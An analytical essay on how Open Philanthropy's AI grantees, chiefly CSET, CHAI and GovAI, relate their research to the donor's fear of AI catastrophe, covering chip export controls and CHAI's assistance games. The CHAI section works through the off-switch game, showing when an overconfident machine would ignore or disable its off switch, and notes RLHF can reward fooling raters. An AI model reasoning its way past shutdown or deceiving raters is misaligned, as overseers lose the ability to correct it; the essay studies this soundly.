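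Much of CSET's early work was about AI workers and immigration. Zachary Arnold's *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (September 2019) examined how immigration rules affected the supply of AI workers. *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (December 2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, found that most foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed to work there. CSET's researchers argued that skilled immigration was good for national security as well as the economy. Officials at the time tended to accept the economic benefit but see a security risk, because foreigners might steal secrets or take their training home. Toner had shown a congressional commission a chart of patent holders moving between countries, with a net gain of about 190,000 for the United States and a net loss of about 50,000 for China. She expected a chart of AI researchers to look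 similar.

Other reports tried to measure what China was doing. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (December 2019) that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, while some Americans had been quoting tens of billions. They called the estimate provisional. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy used the Chinese military's purchasing records in *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021) to find out what kinds of AI it was buying.

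Several CSET reports dealt with chips. An early memo identified chokepoints, the places in the supply chain where the United States and its allies could block China's access to chipmaking equipment. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Carrick Flynn, February 2020) argued for tighter rules on semiconductor exports. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) discussed the security benefits of keeping China dependent on others for its chips.

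CSET also wrote about the accidents and arms races that had worried its donor. In 2019 it advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, to build a national AI testing site and develop standards for AI safety and reliability. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019), by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, considered how the United States could work with China and Russia to make AI safer, which was Danzig's hardest recommendation. *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (July 2021), by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, described how ordinary AI systems could fail and cause serious harm.

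CSET had already produced more than 120 reports when The Hoya covered its 2021 renewal, so these eight are a small selection. They show the range of its early work, but finding out how much of that work dealt with accidents would take a count by subject. The share was probably smaller than the two in eight here, because this selection deliberately includes reports about accidents.

### Did CSET steer the chip controls?

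On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced export controls that stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries. According to CSIS, its researcher Greg Allen identified four aims in the rules: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, American chip-design software, American chipmaking machines, and the American parts China would need to build such machines itself.

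*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, a 2024 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, blamed CSET for the export controls, which it said gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by the center. It argued that senior White House officials who had worked at CSET were well placed to dictate what the controls contained, and that they had written at length about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. The article also accused think tanks close to effective altruism of pushing a hostile policy toward China by describing AI as a new arms race.

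There is some evidence for this. In September 2020, while he led CSET, Matheny asked Congress for joint controls with allied countries on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Khan called for semiconductor controls in several CSET publications, and in April 2021 he joined the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Matheny also took a White House job in 2021. Flynn had been assistant director of GovAI, so at least one of the people behind CSET's chip research came from the donor's circle.

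Some effective altruists say that CSET was known for trying to ease tensions with China, and that its early research countered exaggerated claims about China's progress in AI. They say its staff thought these claims were false and made an arms race more likely. They concede that its work on export controls was more ambiguous, but argue that the controls set China back without directly speeding up AI in the United States, so they need not bring dangerous systems closer. Other effective altruists reply that the controls are a central example of hostility toward China, because their advocates mostly wrote about beating China in AI.

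Both sides of that exchange rely heavily on memory and impressions, but some of the published record supports the defenders. Acharya and Arnold's spending estimate undercut a popular claim. In the 2019 interview, Toner said that AI was more like electricity than nuclear weapons, because it would gradually improve many kinds of systems and there would be no moment when one country "had" it. She thought it was premature to put AI weapons at the center of the discussion. She also rejected the idea that China would win because it could collect more data on its citizens, since consumer data would be of little use on a battlefield.

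Three accounts from outside CSET and outside effective altruism help to show what part it played:

- A critic of the controls credits CSET with the central idea. The writer of Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* traced it, "as far as this author knows", to articles that Flynn and Khan published in 2020. The National Security Commission on AI mentioned "choke points" 14 times in its 2021 report and favored chipmaking equipment as the target. Matheny was a member of that commission, though, so its report is not an independent sign that CSET's idea had spread.
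- Alan Estevez, who took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022, began hearing from White House officials soon afterward. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* has him at breakfast with two of them, Tarun Chhabra and Matheny. Several former officials named Chhabra's skill and determination as central to making the policy happen, according to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. Estevez also recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than his department did.
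- The American Institute of Physics described Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, did so ten days after the announcement.

These accounts suggest that CSET's researchers supplied an important idea and that at least one of its founders pressed for the policy from inside the government, but none suggests that CSET as an organization directed it. The officials who directed it had their own reasons and disagreements, and an administration that already wanted to restrict chip exports had good reason to hire people who knew about chips. Without evidence of what Sullivan and Chhabra would have done without CSET, nobody can tell how much difference it made.

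"Directed" is also too strong because CSET's research was mostly about chipmaking equipment, while the best-known part of the October rules banned selling advanced chips. Khan's interest in keeping China dependent on foreign chips is even an argument against that ban, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them.

Open Philanthropy still bears responsibility even though Matheny and Khan had left CSET. CSET had promised to prepare people for important policy jobs, and Open Philanthropy thought this was worth funding. If a former CSET researcher helps write a rule for the White House, the grant has worked as intended, whether or not the rule is good.

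### Toner's view of the controls in 2025

80,000 Hours interviewed Toner again in September 2025, when she was CSET's interim executive director. She still thought the case for controlling chipmaking equipment was straightforward. She judged export controls by what the other country would do instead. It would be pointless to stop selling light bulbs to a country that could buy them anywhere else. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and a country that can't buy them will take a long time to replace them.

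This test also explains an apparent reversal. It favors controls on a machine that nobody else can build, but opposes them on research and software that anyone can download. In 2019 Toner had warned the congressional commission against treating AI as something the United States could keep inside its borders. She argued that researchers shared their results and software freely, so restrictions would mainly drive the best of them to Canada, Britain or back to China.

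She was less sure about controls on the chips themselves, which she thought involved more tradeoffs. She also thought the public argument over chips had drawn attention away from equipment, where the government had granted many licenses and enforced the rules poorly. She doubted that the controls had damaged relations as much as people assumed. By 2015 at the latest, Chinese leaders were saying that they expected the United States to cut them off, and American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term confirmed this for them. She thought the equipment controls had probably added little to the hostility, while the effect of the chip controls was more debatable. CSET had recommended the equipment controls, so she was partly judging her own organization's work.

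Toner's strongest criticism of the chip export controls was that nobody had agreed on their purpose. Officials first spoke of military uses and human rights abuses. But drones and other weapons mostly need small chips, and face recognition doesn't need the huge clusters of data-center chips that the rules targeted. Officials then said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which she thought made more sense. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, defined winning as selling more chips than China, which would mean exporting more of them. She thought the policy had survived this confusion because hurting China was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on.

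Allen's list of four aims doesn't contradict her, because it covers what the rules would deny China but not the reasons for denying it. Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, two CSET research fellows, had raised the question before her in a paper asking whether the government's goals for export controls were clear, and Schneider (2022) discussed it with them a month after the October announcement. CSET's staff kept helping with the details. In 2024 its researchers asked the Commerce Department to clarify whether the controls covered ordinary processors that can also run AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024). Technical advisers can do this kind of work whether they support the policy or doubt it.

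Toner also rejected the comparison to a race, in which, she told Wiblin, someone finishes first and coming second is worthless. AI would be like that if the first country to build a system that could improve itself then pulled ahead permanently, but she thought it was far from clear that this would happen. If AI instead spreads gradually into many uses, the two countries will keep competing and a small lead at any one moment will matter little. Treating the competition as winner-take-all is risky, she said, because it makes some dangerous tradeoffs look obviously worthwhile.

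### Did this work make an arms race less likely?

CSET's research on spending, standards and cooperation was the kind of work the donor had hoped for in 2019, but signs that it changed officials' thinking are hard to find. According to Toner, opposition to China had been one of the few points of agreement in Washington for several years, and by 2025 the US and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". She blamed this partly on officials who did not yet agree that advanced AI was a serious problem, and partly on an already bad relationship. Danzig's proposal to work with opponents had made almost no progress.

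The chip controls are CSET's clearest influence on policy, and their effect on an arms race depends on how each side responds. A large American lead could give companies and officials time to be careful, but it could also convince China that it must catch up whatever the consequences. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment, found that the controls had significantly hampered Chinese chipmaking, but that China was spending more on its own advanced chips and American firms were losing sales that fund their research. If China eventually builds its own supply chain, the United States will also lose its control over China's supply of advanced chips, which might have helped enforce a future agreement on AI.

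The people who argued for the controls usually did so in terms of superiority, which Danzig had warned officials not to pursue single-mindedly. By the donor's 2019 reasoning, CSET's most influential work therefore probably increased the risk of an arms race, at least in the short run, though the effect could be small if the administration would have acted anyway. That doesn't mean the donor regrets it. The donor's leaders wrote in 2025 that they now want democracies to keep their lead in AI, and Muehlhauser has said that he sees both advantages and drawbacks in export controls.

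In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw officials into regulating AI too early. The US chip export controls of October 2022 were a heavy intervention of roughly that kind, though the donor was probably thinking of restrictions on American developers. Its list of risks did not include the possibility that a think tank set up to advise one side of a rivalry might help that side compete harder.

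## How closely does CHAI's research follow its donor's concern?

CHAI's director, unlike CSET's, openly shares the donor's fear. Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and in lectures and newspaper articles, that machines more capable than people could escape human control. CHAI gives a similar reason for its work. It expects AI research to produce machines that outperform people in many areas, and it warns of "negative and perhaps irreversible outcomes for humans" because nobody can predict what such machines will do.

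But CHAI's researchers also publish papers about social media feeds, self-driving cars and the diagnosis of hepatitis B. So there is a gap here too, though it is smaller than CSET's and harder to classify.

### What the donor hoped for in 2016

Open Philanthropy wanted CHAI to help make AI safety a recognized field within mainstream AI research. It thought a center would make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would give people already working on the subject more time for it. It found that other philanthropists had often funded new academic centers when building fields. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks it cared about.

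It listed some topics that CHAI might study, including how a machine could learn people's values from text and video, how to state a goal that contains vague terms such as "health" or "death", and how to deal with people's inconsistency. These topics are close to the donor's fear of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. The hopes for the field were less closely tied to that fear, because a researcher could help make AI safety respectable while working on almost any part of it.

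By its own account, CHAI has made progress on the looser hopes. Russell wrote in *Progress Report* (2020) that attendance at its annual workshop grew from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, and that just over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of its first doctoral students, got a post at MIT. As far as CHAI knew, he was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about the risk of misaligned AI. Other students went to Princeton and DeepMind. Russell also added the risks of AI, and his proposed solution, to the fourth edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use.

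Russell wrote this the year before the donor renewed CHAI's grant, so he had reason to choose his best examples. Some of these students would probably have worked on AI safety anyway. Still, the job offers are easy to verify and are what Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

In July 2017 the donor also gave $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, mostly to supply CHAI with services such as web development and event coordination. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on such services.

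### Russell's public campaign

Russell has spent much of his time since 2016 trying to persuade people outside AI research. In the Munk Debates, a public debate series, he argued that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, and they reached tens of millions of people, according to Russell (2022), *CHAI Progress Report*. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and he discussed existential risk with the British Foreign Office.

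Open Philanthropy paid for a small part of this campaign, giving $17,000 to a publicity firm, Press Shop, to help promote *Human Compatible*. Though small, the payment is unusually clear evidence of what the donor valued, because it funded publicity for Russell's argument about the dangers of advanced AI, not research.

Russell also campaigns against autonomous weapons and made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) about them. He gave two reasons why these weapons bear on existential risk. If governments can't agree to restrict machines that decide to kill people, they may find it harder to restrict other kinds of AI. And if people lose control of an AI system, that system will be more dangerous in a world full of computer-operated weapons.

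CHAI does not always lead with loss of control. *Our Research* introduces the center with the same technical problem in milder words, saying that current AI maximizes stand-ins for value, such as clicks or dollars, and that nobody knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into something a computer can optimize. But Russell wrote in 2020 that openness about the motive makes research on risk more legitimate among AI researchers.

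### Assistance games

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which a designer gives a system a fixed objective and the system pursues it as if it were complete and correct. If the designer left something out, a more capable system will do more damage. He proposes building machines that aim to help people get what they want but are uncertain what that is, and that treat people's behavior as evidence about it.

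An assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The unknown part is usually written θ. If the person is building a house, θ might be the finished design. The machine starts with a range of possible designs, each with a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches her build. The two players together try to maximize

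E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

where R is the reward at step t, s_t is the state of the environment, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the machine, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over everything that is uncertain, including θ.

The machine's reward depends on what the person really wants, even if she can't describe it or rates the result wrongly, so in principle the machine gains nothing by fooling her.

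### Why an uncertain machine might let itself be switched off

Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person can let it continue or switch it off.

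Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if she wants them gone and −30 if the box contains something she needs. She knows which is true, but the robot is 80% sure that she wants them gone.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −30) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and waits, she lets it continue when the plan is good and switches it off when the plan is bad, so the expected value is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8.

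The robot does best by waiting, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is 8 − 2 = 6, which equals the expected loss the owner can prevent (0.2 × 30). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

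The result depends on the owner. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot and for an owner who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, owner always right | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The robot does better by ignoring the fallible owner once it is more than about 96% confident. Sometimes this is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. (They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, which is more favorable to people than my flat 10% error rate, but the pattern is similar.) But if the robot is 99% confident and wrong, it throws away the papers, and the owner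 never gets the chance to stop it.

This is a small-scale version of the accident the donor fears, in which a capable system with a slightly wrong goal resists correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said the two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all of its AI systems. They thanked both CHAI and the Open Philanthropy Project for support.

Russell claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem. He conceded that a machine with bad starting assumptions could come to believe, falsely, that it knew exactly what people wanted, and could then resist being shut down. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the machine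 could learn what the person wants only through the off switch. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Their model also assumes a machine whose goal is whatever the person wants. Nobody yet knows how to build such a machine reliably, and a critic could fairly call that the hardest part of the problem.

### Work on present-day systems

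CHAI's work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, has the strongest present-day justification. In *Progress Report* (2023), Russell called them some of the largest AI systems in use and said they were already causing preventable harm. In 2022 CHAI hired Jonathan Stray, who had written *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), to work on them full time. He also helped write a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms should be liable for contributing to harm, whatever type of algorithm they use.

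For Russell, recommender systems are also an example of the control problem. A company tells a system to maximize the time people spend on a site, and he thinks that doing so has pushed users toward extremes. Recommender systems also reveal a gap in his theory. The simplest assistance games assume that people's preferences never change, and Russell admitted that a machine built on this assumption might freely alter what people want. Such a machine could make people easier to please instead of helping them. Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues worked on this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The paper is about social media, but a far more capable system could manipulate people in the same way.

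CHAI's studies of how robots cooperate with people also serve two purposes. A robot has to infer what a person is trying to do, and Russell reported that real people proved more complicated than simple models allow. This finding is useful to anyone who builds household robots. It is also a reason for caution about the off-switch result, which depends on how well the machine understands human mistakes.

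Some of the links to catastrophe are much weaker. Russell's 2020 report cites *Altruistic Autonomy* (2018), a paper on reducing congestion on roads shared by self-driving cars and human drivers, as an early study of interactions between many people and many AI systems. He hoped such work would help avoid "potentially catastrophic outcomes" when many AI systems interact. It may, but the link is so loose that almost any paper about several machines could be justified in the same way.

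The research on robustness, meaning how well a system holds up in unusual or hostile conditions, needs less explaining. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, several of them from CHAI, showed how to beat programs that play the board game Go better than any human. Russell described the winning method as a silly strategy that no human would fall for. He concluded that it isn't enough for an AI system to seem to work, and that its designers should be able to prove that it will. The same lesson applies to any system that people trust because it has done well so far.

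### An assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the assistance game to a much harder problem than the earlier studies had, since those usually used about ten possible goals or fewer. In the new problem, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 designs.

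Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning method. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing, becoming the useless machine that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned about. Laidlaw's team then separated prediction from action, using a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which actions will earn a reward, and a search program to choose a move based on those predictions.

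The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data. Without help, the simulated person finished 71% of the house in 200 building actions. With the new assistant, the pair finished 80%, and the person needed 158 actions. The assistant built about 27% of the house. In a separate study, real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

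Laidlaw and colleagues justified this work almost entirely by the faults of current AI assistants. Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the answers and the system learns to produce answers that rate well. This can reward the system for fooling its raters, and it discourages the system from asking what the user meant. The authors hope that assistance games will eventually replace RLHF. Russell, a coauthor, has promoted assistance games as protection against losing control of AI, but a reader who knew only this paper could take them for a way to make better software.

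CHAI's recent news items are similarly mixed. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Khanh Nguyen and colleagues study when a system should hand control to an expert instead of acting on its own, a question close to the off-switch problem. Other items cover flattery by chatbots, political neutrality in AI, and what caring for people could teach AI researchers.

### Who chooses the subjects?

CHAI's publication list makes its agenda look more scattered than it is. The list includes papers by professors at several universities, as well as visitors and affiliates, many of whom have other employers and grants. It contains a review of COVID-19 tests and a study of which programming languages people use in various jobs. Open Philanthropy probably paid for very little of this work.

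Some entries even seem to conflict with CHAI's main idea. Satinder Singh, one of the professors named in the 2016 grant, co-wrote *Reward is Enough* (2021), which argues that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Russell thinks that machines which maximize a fixed reward are dangerous. Both claims could be true, since a machine can be intelligent without being safe, but a director who assigned topics probably wouldn't have chosen this one.

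Russell's 2020 report includes a rough measure of how often people associated with CHAI work on other subjects. Since July 2016, 33 of the 44 papers by Dorsa Sadigh, a Berkeley graduate who had worked with CHAI, and 12 of the 21 by Jaime Fernández Fisac were on topics directly related to CHAI's goals. Together that is 45 of 65, or about 69%. The share for everyone on CHAI's list is almost certainly lower, because CHAI did the counting and chose these two because it considered them likely to make substantial contributions to safety.

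Students also had a good deal of freedom. Russell said the graduate students especially valued being able to disagree with one another and to pursue research for moral reasons. Many probably came to CHAI because they already shared its concern, and the admissions committee was seeing more applicants who mentioned the center.

CHAI's publishing strategy also affected its choice of subjects. Russell wanted to change how all AI researchers think, not just those in what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". So CHAI sent most of its papers to the leading conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, where reviewers generally expect experiments on problems they recognize, such as games and robots. The donor had asked for a place within mainstream AI research, and the effort to get it probably explains some of the gap between the donor's concern and CHAI's subjects.

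A few CHAI researchers did write about extinction directly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined how 29 areas of AI research bear on existential risk. They argued that AI could threaten humanity before it became superintelligent. They also identified a danger from interactions among separate AI systems, which Russell said would be a significant part of CHAI's future research.

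### A difference over method

The more serious gap today may be in method. The topics Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016 began with inverse reinforcement learning, or working out someone's goals from their behavior. Assistance games grew out of that idea. Since then, AI companies have built their most capable systems by training large language models on text and adjusting them with human feedback. Russell objected in 2023 that nobody designs these models in the traditional sense, because the principles by which they work are unknown. He wants to rebuild AI on foundations that allow proofs of safety.

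Redwood Research, which received one of the donor's large recent grants for technical work, assumes that an AI system might try to disable its off switch and looks for ways to control it anyway. CHAI wants to build systems that have no reason to disable their off switches. Both groups fear the same thing, but Redwood's approach could apply to the models companies already have, while CHAI's would require companies to train models differently.

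Which approach looks better depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. The donor now thinks it might arrive within a few years, and replacing the foundations of the field that quickly would be very hard. In 2020 Russell thought that AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard model without convincing evidence that his alternative works in practice. A Minecraft assistant is a real advance on ten-goal puzzles, but it is a long way from a chatbot, and Laidlaw and colleagues only outlined how to apply their method to language models. CHAI's work could matter much more if transformative AI takes longer to arrive, or if nobody can make today's models safe by supervising them.

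Some of CHAI's researchers have moved away from Russell's method. Rachel Freedman and others at the center contributed to a 2023 survey of the limits of RLHF, and she later helped develop a way to make language models flatter their users less. So part of the difference is between the donor's recent priorities and Russell's program, and the work of CHAI's younger researchers is already somewhat closer to those priorities.

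Open Philanthropy did not criticize CHAI's method in its 2016 and 2021 write-ups, though Berkeley staff reviewed them before publication. The 2021 renewal raised its funding from about $1.1 million a year to about $2.4 million, well short of the $7 million a year that Russell had said the center could eventually use. The $2.4 million is also less than 1% of what the donor spent in 2025 on technical AI safety, security and field-building. The renewal covered five years, so the next one would be due in about 2026, and its size would be good evidence of what the donor now thinks of Russell's approach.

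## Do AI governance groups and established think tanks show the same gap?

The early plans of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reflected its donor's concern about existential risk. GovAI was formed in 2018 as the successor to two research groups that the political scientist Allan Dafoe had started, one at Yale in 2016 and one at Oxford in 2017. In its research agenda, *AI Governance*, published that August, Dafoe (2018) explained that he was concentrating on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the donor Jaan Tallinn, and Richard Danzig. He also thanked Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot, who all later joined CSET.

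Dafoe described four sources of catastrophe:

- Totalitarian rule that nobody can overthrow, because the rulers have lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance.
- War between great powers, perhaps nuclear, if AI tempts one of them to strike first or makes a crisis move faster than people can manage.
- AI systems that outperform people broadly but don't fully share human values, which could lead to extinction. He thought this much more likely if companies and countries were racing.
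- A slow loss of what people value, as competition keeps forcing everyone to trade their real aims for power and wealth.

GovAI's founder shared the donor's concern, but he also wanted researchers to study nearly all of AI's possible effects on politics. His list of subjects included job losses, inequality, public opinion, the international economy and near-term security. He put inequality and surveillance under a heading on forms of government, which fits his fear that AI could move power from the public to a small elite. So a GovAI paper about wages doesn't show that GovAI has left its original plan.

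### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left Oxford for administrative reasons, not because of its research subjects. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university center depended on his appointment, according to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. GovAI's staff also expected less paperwork at an independent charity, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

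The people around GovAI kept close ties to the donor. The new organization raised $3.8 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, was its legal and financial host. GovAI's report on 2021 lists Toner and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, among its advisers.

A reader of the announcement asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study AI company regulation. A GovAI staff member replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest. He added that most of GovAI's policy work had been "(small c) conservative" and had rarely taken a side on whether there should be more regulation. This caution is odd for a group whose founder feared extinction, but it fits Muehlhauser's view that nobody yet knew which rules would help.

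Some of the Oxford-era work had little to do with AI. Of the 24 publications that GovAI listed under its research headings for 2021, seven were in political science and international relations, including a study of how a country's reputation for resolve affects bargaining in a crisis. Dafoe and his coauthors were academics with research interests of their own, much like the professors on CHAI's publication list.

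### GovAI's recent work

By 2025 GovAI had become more like a policy institute. It moved its main office from Oxford to London that April, and its researchers advised AI companies on their safety policies. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 publications, many with outside coauthors. The table sorts them by subject, though several fit more than one row.

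| Subject | Publications | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety practices and regulation for the most capable models | 9 | How outsiders could check whether companies keep their safety commitments |
| AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | 7 | How to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person |
| Economics, data centers and computing power | 5 | Whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates |
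| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | How to turn tests of an AI system into an estimate of the risk of bioterrorism |
| Opinions of the public and officials | 2 | What British and American people think about AI |
| General reviews of AI risk | 2 | The International AI Safety Report |

About half of these, in the rows on regulation, weapons and general risk, bear directly on dangers the donor names, but most of that work concerns harms well short of extinction. For example, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI made 10 percentage points more science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equated to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by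 the increase of 0.85 percentage points), which fits the donor's wider category of global catastrophic risk. Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reached similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty.

GovAI's economic work is further from the donor's fear of existential risk. Its researchers helped estimate that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done at American companies, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their software. They also took part in a trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. In 2016 Karnofsky expected to leave work on how automation affects jobs to other funders.

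GovAI's website describes threats to security as the central focus of its research, but GovAI says there that it also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy. It includes these subjects on the grounds that solutions to many of AI's risks are "intertwined". This is plausible in some cases. For example, a rule requiring companies to report what their models can do would help officials who worry about jobs as well as those who worry about weapons. But it is hard to see how a trial of legal software would help prevent a catastrophe, except by showing how quickly AI is spreading.

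The donor may care less about any one paper than about the person who writes it. GovAI lets its three-month fellows choose their own supervised project, and about 60% of its alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year later. If a fellow writes about the labor market and then joins the British government's AI Security Institute, the donor's field-building money has achieved its purpose.

GovAI has changed how it describes its work more than what it works on. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, opened the 2025 report with a letter about protecting the public from harms "ranging from economic dislocation to threats to national security", and did not mention extinction. Dafoe had written for people who already worried about extreme risks, while Garfinkel was describing a group that advises governments and companies. But GovAI has not dropped its concern about extreme risks. Recent items on its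 website include one on an "intelligence explosion" that would compress years of progress into months, alongside others on autonomous drones and on how government workers use AI.

Open Philanthropy remained a major funder of GovAI, so it could have noticed any change it disliked. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to GovAI from February 2025, totaling $3.4 million, and Good Ventures' database lists another $2.8 million from that June. The three grants equal a little over half of GovAI's 2025 spending, though GovAI may spend the money over a longer period.

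### A center named after the risk

Framing and agenda are reversed at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded it in 2012 and named it after the danger they feared. Its researchers study pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and volcanic eruptions as well as AI. In 2022 Luke Kemp, then at the center, and his colleagues called for more research on whether climate change could cause societies to collapse or humans to go extinct. The same year Lara Mani, another of its researchers, urged governments to prepare for very large eruptions.

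Much of this work would seem irrelevant to a donor who feared only AI, but the center is open about its motive. The gap there also reflects a difference of opinion about which dangers are large enough to matter. Many longtermists think climate change is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and an eruption that cooled the planet for a few years would probably be a global catastrophe that humanity survived. A center can therefore have "existential risk" in its name even if few of its papers deal with extinction.

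The Cambridge and Oxford groups also overlap. Tallinn has given money to GovAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped build the Cambridge center and now directs an AI program at another Cambridge institute, sits on GovAI's board. Specialist groups like these draw on a small circle of people who already agree that the risk is serious, so they need much less persuading than a defense think tank does.

### CNAS and projects on accidents

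CNAS had been writing about American defense for years before Open Philanthropy funded it. The early grants were small and specific. In August 2017, CNAS received $260,000 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. The main reason for it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*, was that the funder broadly agreed with Danzig that security officials should spend more time on accidents and emergent risks.

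In the resulting report, *Technology Roulette*, Danzig followed that purpose closely and framed the danger as a problem of military planning. The donor could be fairly sure of this beforehand because the draft already existed.

A later grant of $101,187 paid for experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to form a working group and look for what Open Philanthropy called confidence-building measures. These are steps that rival countries take to avoid starting a conflict by mistake. Although the group's subject was military AI, its work fit the donor's concern because it was meant to prevent the kind of war that Dafoe had listed among his four catastrophes.

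Another $116,744 supported "projects related to AI and security" by Paul Scharre of CNAS. That description is much broader. Scharre has written about how an AI arms race could lead countries to neglect safety and about how the United States can compete with China, and either subject would fit.

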